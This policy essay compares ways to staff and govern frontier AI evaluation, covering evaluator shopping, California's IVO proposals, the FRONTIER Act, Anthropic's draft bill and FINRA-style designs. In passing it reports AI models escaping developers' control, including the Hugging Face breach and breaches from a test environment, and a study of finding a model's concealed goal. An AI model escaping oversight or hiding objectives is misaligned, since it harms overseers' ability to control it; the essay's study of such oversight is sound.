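In the years before 2008, banks created large numbers of securities from home loans and paid agencies to rate them. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those given that rating in 2006. The US government had officially recognised the main agencies and used their ratings in its own rules, so accreditation did not prevent the failure and may have increased reliance on the ratings.

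Conflicts of interest were only part of the cause. The agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. An older comparison better isolates the effect of who pays. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied a few years in the early 1970s when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds, but the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974.

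Frontier AI resembles the mortgage market in some worrying ways. The product is new, the evaluators have a short record, and a few large clients could provide most of the work. A developer could also shop for a favourable evaluator, as issuers shopped for ratings. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that quietly tries five evaluators has a 41% chance of obtaining at least one pass:

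1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A regulator could make it much harder for developers to shop for a favorable evaluation by requiring them to register every evaluation before it begins and disclose all the results to the state. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require this. The state would need to define "evaluation" carefully so that developers could still hire a red team early in development without each experiment becoming an official examination.

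### California considers assigning the examiners

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and the resulting report, published in November, addresses several of these weaknesses. According to CalMatters, it recommends licensing IVOs, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or expertise, and considering whether officials should assign auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. Assigning auditors would bring California closer to the Gujarat experiment, but they would still depend on developers' money unless the state also controlled payment.

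Under the proposal, the IVOs would turn mandatory state standards into test procedures and assess models continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the IVOs would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would fix one of the largest gaps in the September laws, which let the state approve an auditor without seeing its findings. The proposal is not binding unless the Legislature acts.

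The state would also need people who can tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, and reading reports would not be enough to do that. An agency could plant a known flaw in a model and give that model to several evaluators, much as a laboratory inspector might send out a sample with known contents. Anthropic researchers tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). They trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only prompt the model and read its answers, without access to its weights or training data.

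Four teams are too few to establish how much access an examiner needs, and researchers who plant a flaw know that there is something to find. But the exercise suggests that a regulator should check what the developer let an evaluator see before blaming the evaluator for missing a problem.

### Government staff, private evaluators or the developer's employees

A regulator could draw examiners from government, from accredited private organisations, or, as the FAA does with Boeing, from the developer's own staff. The scores in this table are judgements based on the arrangements described so far, and a new law could change most of them.

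| Examiners | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Medium to high, especially on security | Medium while access is voluntary | High from the developer, lower from politics | Low |
| Accredited private evaluators | High in their specialties | Low to medium | Low if the developer chooses and pays, medium to high if the state does | Low, but able to grow |
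| Developer's employees acting for the regulator | High | High | Low | High |

Government examiners can work with classified information and do not depend on developers for future contracts. CAISI, the US testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, both test frontier models and built up this work through voluntary agreements. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before release. A developer that can end such an agreement has some influence over how the examiners use it.

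Governments also have their own interests. CAISI sits within the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and an official might be reluctant to delay a model that the president considers important in competition with China. Hiring is also difficult because federal agencies cannot match industry pay.

The European Union reduces the hiring problem by using outside experts. TNW reports that 60 independent specialists joined the EU's scientific panel in June 2026. They can warn the European Commission about a model that poses a concrete risk across the Union, which activates the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel does not replace a permanent testing staff, but its members don't need a developer's invitation to get access.

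Private evaluators can specialise, and they can pay staff more than an agency can. Their numbers could grow with steady demand, although a new firm needs access to frontier models to build its skills. Evaluators can also create risks, as the breaches from Irregular's test environment showed, so accreditation should cover an examiner's containment and security as well as its tests.

A developer's employees know its systems best and already have access to them, but the company controls their careers. Any who hold shares would also have a financial reason to approve a release. Employees are therefore a poor choice to decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe. They would be better suited to frequent checks with a clear answer, such as whether monitoring was running, especially if the regulator could inspect the same records.

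A small agency team could not do all the testing. Based on this comparison, private evaluators could do most of it, provided that the agency assigned them, paid them from a fee on developers and repeated some of their work. Government staff should handle the most sensitive risks and keep enough expertise to challenge the evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic offered independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the offer. Such an embedded evaluator would work inside the developer but answer to an outside organisation.

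The arrangement could solve much of the access problem. An evaluator who can read internal reports and talk to engineers can learn about models that are never released and tests that went wrong. METR wanted this kind of access after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. But working beside the same people every day could make an evaluator more sympathetic to them, so the outside organisation should rotate its staff.

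A pledge is weaker than a right of entry because the company can decide whom to admit, narrow the access later, or end it after an unwelcome report. Within days, Newsom asked his officials whether California should require every large frontier developer to embed designated IVOs for periodic audits. The November recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), call for mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. If the Legislature adopts the recommendations, California would require developers to provide the access they have offered voluntarily, and the state would decide who qualifies to enter.

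Embedded evaluators would also need permission to report dangers outside the company. An evaluator at OpenAI might have recognised the danger of the first escape in May sooner than the company's leaders did, but a strict confidentiality agreement would have allowed the evaluator to report it only to those leaders. A law could require evaluators to notify the regulator directly of any escape, and forbid the developer to withdraw their access while officials investigate.

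## How do the US proposals divide the work?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to have frontier models tested or approved before release. Federal agencies review some models by agreement, and in June the government used export controls to stop two of them. The proposals to replace this arrangement differ most over who could block a release and what they would have to prove.

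### Review without a statute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The three agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for such models. The administration has not published the framework.

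The order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

The process measures only cyber capabilities, so it could fail to cover a model that is dangerous in biology. Developers can also refuse to take part. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for AI models.

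Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to halt Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thomas reports that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The government could act fast, but no published standard had specified what either company's safeguards needed to achieve.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord did not rule out regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

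### The proposals side by side

In June Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a plan for federal regulation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have a government agency act on what developers and outside evaluators report. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. OpenAI would build on the expertise of CAISI, the government's testing centre.

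More proposals followed in July. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the House of Representatives. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

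The table compares these plans with Thomas's design, the Cato Institute's specialised bodies, and a dedicated agency like Salvador's imagined Federal AI Administration. "Open" means that the proposal, or Thomas's account of it, does not settle the point.

| Proposal | Sets acceptable risk | Writes specifications | Tests | Decides on compliance | Can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | Law lists the risks; developer and evaluator judge what is significant | Developers, with agency guidance | Developer and independent evaluator | Agency, from listed violations | Agency or court |
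| Anthropic, October draft bill | Congress, for blocking a model | Developers and evaluators | Developer and registered evaluator | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Federal judge |
| OpenAI's framework | Open | Open | CAISI's expertise as the core | Open | Open |
| Google's FARO | Developers at first, then FARO | FARO, with federal experts | Developers; independent auditors later | Developer attests, auditors check | Open |
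| Hassabis's body | Open | Industry-funded body | Open | Open | Open |
| Treasury-backed plan | Open | New regulator under the SEC | Open | Open | Open |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, by weighing benefits against risk | Licensed evaluators, whose plans Commerce approves | Developer and licensed evaluator | Licensed evaluator | Commerce Secretary |
| Thomas's design | Private body, with supervisor's approval | Private body's technical staff | Private body's examiners | Its staff, then its board | Private body before release, supervisor afterwards |
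| Cato Institute | Existing agencies and CAISI | Specialised private bodies | Specialised private bodies | Private bodies, provisionally | Existing agencies |
| New expert agency | Congress and the agency | Agency | Developer, with agency retests | Agency | Agency |

Google's plan would start with little outside testing. Each developer would write its own safety framework and attest, before a major release, that it had followed it. Auditors would check this once a year using a predefined set of documents, let the company correct problems before they finished the report, and send the report to FARO confidentially. An auditor limited to such documents probably would not have found the misconfiguration in Anthropic's test environment. Auditors would examine the models themselves only after FARO had adopted technical standards, and Google gives no date for that.

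### How the FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk

The FRONTIER Act is unusual because it defines how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion a year to its users and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the test would tolerate almost a 10% chance of catastrophe each year:

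$100 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.1

Regulators could reject such a crude calculation, but the definition sets no firm limit they could use instead. The FAA's guideline of one in a billion, by contrast, is the same however useful an airliner is. The bill also leaves much of the weighing to private evaluators, who would therefore help decide how much risk the public bears.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these evaluators after approving their plans, including their benchmarks and methods. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, likes this arrangement because competing evaluators could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but catastrophes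 are rare, so a lenient evaluator might work for years before anyone noticed.

The duties depend on the developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only a "very large" developer, one that over three years has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, must hire a licensed evaluator. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending, needs only an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework.

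The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lets the Under Secretary raise this threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If training becomes cheaper, as Salvador expected, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

### Where Anthropic's plan departs from the FAA

Unlike an aircraft maker, a developer could release its product without approval under Anthropic's framework, and the agency would need a reason to intervene. The framework suggests four violations that could supply one:

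- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could then pursue fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

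Three of the four violations concern missing or poor examination, and the fourth depends on what the developer or evaluator concluded. Anthropic also offers lawmakers an optional safeguard called "cabined discretion", which would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Under this safeguard, if government scientists concluded that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen but a qualified evaluator with full access disagreed, the agency might have no violation to cite. An FAA engineer with similar doubts about an aircraft could withhold the finding of compliance.

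The gap would narrow if the government did the independent evaluation itself, as Anthropic hopes it eventually will. The agency's own conclusion could then count as one of the findings that allow it to act.

The June framework includes requiring the agency to go to court as another option, while the October draft makes it compulsory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. It could do so only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

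This power is much narrower than the one Amodei described when he compared AI models with airplanes. The June framework would let an agency seek a ban on new models because a developer had skipped its evaluation, but under the October draft, a skipped evaluation alone would not be enough to block a model.

Anthropic has understandable reasons to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. The draft would prevent Commerce from halting a model on its own and bar every other federal agency or official from doing so. But protecting a developer from arbitrary orders doesn't require leaving its model on sale while the government prepares a lawsuit. Congress could let the agency issue a short-term order first and require a judge to review it quickly.

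Shakeel Hashim objected in the publication Transformer that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in June, when it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By 20 October, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

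### FINRA writes, examines and punishes

ASTM writes standards for small aeroplanes but can't inspect a factory, fine its owner or ground an aircraft. FINRA writes binding rules for securities brokers, checks whether they comply, and punishes those that don't. Most brokers must be members, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A punished firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

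An AI version of FINRA could therefore carry out most of the functions that aviation divides among standards bodies, manufacturers and the FAA. Examiners would find it easier to tell the rule-writers which tests do not work. But a poor rule, a lenient examination and a mistaken decision could also all come from the same organisation.

The SEC's control over such bodies has grown well beyond the reserve role that its chairman William O. Douglas planned in the 1930s. The Maloney Act extended his hands-off approach from stock exchanges to trading outside them, and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. The 1975 reform made more disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to write its own rules and enforce the law directly. The SEC also put informal pressure on these bodies.

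The Cato Institute expects federal officials to gradually take over a private AI regulator's important decisions in the same way. If they did, Congress would still have to pay for an expert federal regulator.

### Mark Thomas's version for AI

Thomas gives the most detailed design for an AI body of this kind. Any domestic company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervising agency would control this threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to burden or exclude rivals.

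The body's board would write rules and settle disputes. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would similarly give independent governors a majority of two or three. Members would jointly elect the industry governors, so no company would own a seat. A new governor would need majority support from each group.

That last rule would keep out candidates the industry did not respect, but it would also let the industry keep out its critics. On a board with eight independent and six industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate by withholding support. The eight independents could outvote the industry on a rule but could not replace a departing colleague without the industry's consent.

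Examiners would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Every model, including those for internal use, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. Disputes would normally end in a settlement that corrected the problem. The private body could impose lighter measures such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of models already in use. The supervisor could also punish the body for failing to enforce its rules.

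Thomas proposes funding this through a charge on companies that provide computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could easily threaten the examiners' income. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the charge. Developers would also appoint safety officers, who might need a personal licence from the body to sign off evaluations. An officer who approved a misleading evaluation could then lose the licence and be unable to sign off evaluations for any developer.

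Parts of this could start without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the resulting standards, though developers that did not need federal customers could stay out.

### Capture, secrets and presidential control

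In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups insisted that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They argued that technology companies had shown they could not be trusted to write their own rules.

Thomas expects rivalry to limit industry capture, since each rule burdens some developers more than others and those it burdens less will want it enforced. This is plausible for a test that one company passes and another fails, but less convincing when every member would benefit from a weaker rule, such as a longer deadline for reporting escapes. The body would have only a handful of members at first, so they could easily discover their shared interests. They would also need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety at all.

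Testing for national security risks, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, may require classified information. Google proposes getting security clearances for FARO's staff and keeping the government's existing programmes for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Thomas objects to the Treasury-backed plan because the SEC lacks the technical expertise and clearance system to supervise such work. He would instead build the supervisor from CAISI's model-testing staff and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

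Even a cleared private body would need to control what its members learned. An industry governor who saw a rival's failed test might learn where that rival's model was weak. Thomas's proposal to separate examiners from the technical staff who write tests would help, but disputes would still go to a board that included industry governors.

The strongest argument for a private board is that the president could not dismiss it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so making the regulator a separate commission no longer protects its decisions from the White House. Thomas would give the board's governors staggered terms longer than four years and let only the board remove them.

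This protection is limited because the president would still control the supervisor, which would approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new governors. Congress could narrow these powers, but a board that could ignore the president would be hard to defend in court under the private nondelegation doctrine. The design can slow political interference and make it more visible, but it cannot give the board final authority.

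### Several small bodies or one agency

The Cato Institute would divide the work by type of risk. One private body might develop cyber tests under CISA, and another might develop biological tests under the Department of Health and Human Services. The agencies would set minimum requirements and compare how well competing evaluators perform. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing for all of them.

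Dividing the work this way would send biological questions to officials who know biology. It suits a specialised medical model better than a general one, which several bodies might need to examine. There is also no obvious choice among existing agencies to handle loss of control. The Hugging Face breach was both an escape and a cyberattack, so two regulators might each have expected the other to deal with it. Cato acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body, which is why it wants a federal minimum.

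A new expert agency would most resemble the FAA. It could set the acceptable risk, adopt outside standards and refuse approval when the evidence was poor. The public would also know more clearly whom to blame for a mistake. Thomas calls a new agency the cleanest option and the hardest to get through Congress, and warns that it could take years to set up. The FRONTIER Act is meant to save time by putting a new official inside an existing department.

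### A biological risk found a week before release

Suppose that a week before a model's planned release, the developer's outside evaluator concludes that the model can guide an amateur through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. The filters stop most requests but not enough of them. The developer disagrees and wants to go ahead with the release.

Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. If it reported on Thursday, government lawyers would have four days, including a weekend, to petition a court and persuade a judge. The developer could argue that the risk was not imminent, because an attacker would still need months to obtain materials and make the virus. Unless the judge ruled in time, the release could apparently go ahead.

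The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline, but the Commerce Secretary could stop the release without going to court first. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which might cover a model that was about to become available even if an attack was months away. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem if time allowed. A final order could add 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the courts.

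The Secretary would still have to decide to act, and might hesitate to delay an important American product. If the evaluator thought the risk was serious but not imminent, the emergency power would not apply. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model might not have a licensed evaluator to report the risk.

In Thomas's design, a model that failed a required biological test could not go on sale on Monday, and nobody would have to prove that an attack was imminent. The developer could improve its filters, ask for another test or appeal. This protects the public better if the evaluator is right, but if the evaluator is wrong, the developer loses time arguing its case and a rival may release first. If the evaluator had found the danger with a new method rather than a required test, the private body would need an emergency rule, which the supervisor would have to approve by Monday.

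### What about foreign models?

A domestic regulator could delay an American model while a similar one from abroad remained available. Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the rules but would not let them vote on those rules. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model in the United States until the private body had certified the version they planned to sell.

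For models with published weights, the supervisor would keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests. Businesses could deploy only registered versions and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. If a model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for another test.

These rules would work better on businesses than on individuals. A bank would probably avoid an unregistered model because auditors might find it, but a determined person could still download one. Thomas argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That may be true overall, but a person planning a biological attack has little reason to use a registered model.

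Google proposes agreements under which other countries would automatically accept models that FARO had verified. This goes further than the FAA's validation of foreign designs. Thomas also sees mutual recognition as the lasting solution, with each country testing its own developers' models. Mutual recognition would be easiest among allies. The United States and China would each have to trust the other's examiners on what both consider matters of national security.

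### Congress and the White House by December 2026

Senators spent part of September negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block models, and that their deal would override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

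Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, which has already changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers, and it targets laws such as those in California and Illinois. Trahan is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

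Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

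Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Congress would also need to reconcile it with the FRONTIER Act, which would make orders from the Commerce Secretary the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

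AP reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on AI, including on whether federal rules should override state ones and whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

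The White House has supported much less. In March it gave Congress a legislative framework on subjects including child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship. Thomas reported in July that the president's chief of staff was reviewing the Treasury-backed plan, but the accord Trump signed two months later relied on voluntary measures.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. They will also fall short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Any of these designs will therefore need some Republican votes, and probably the president's signature.
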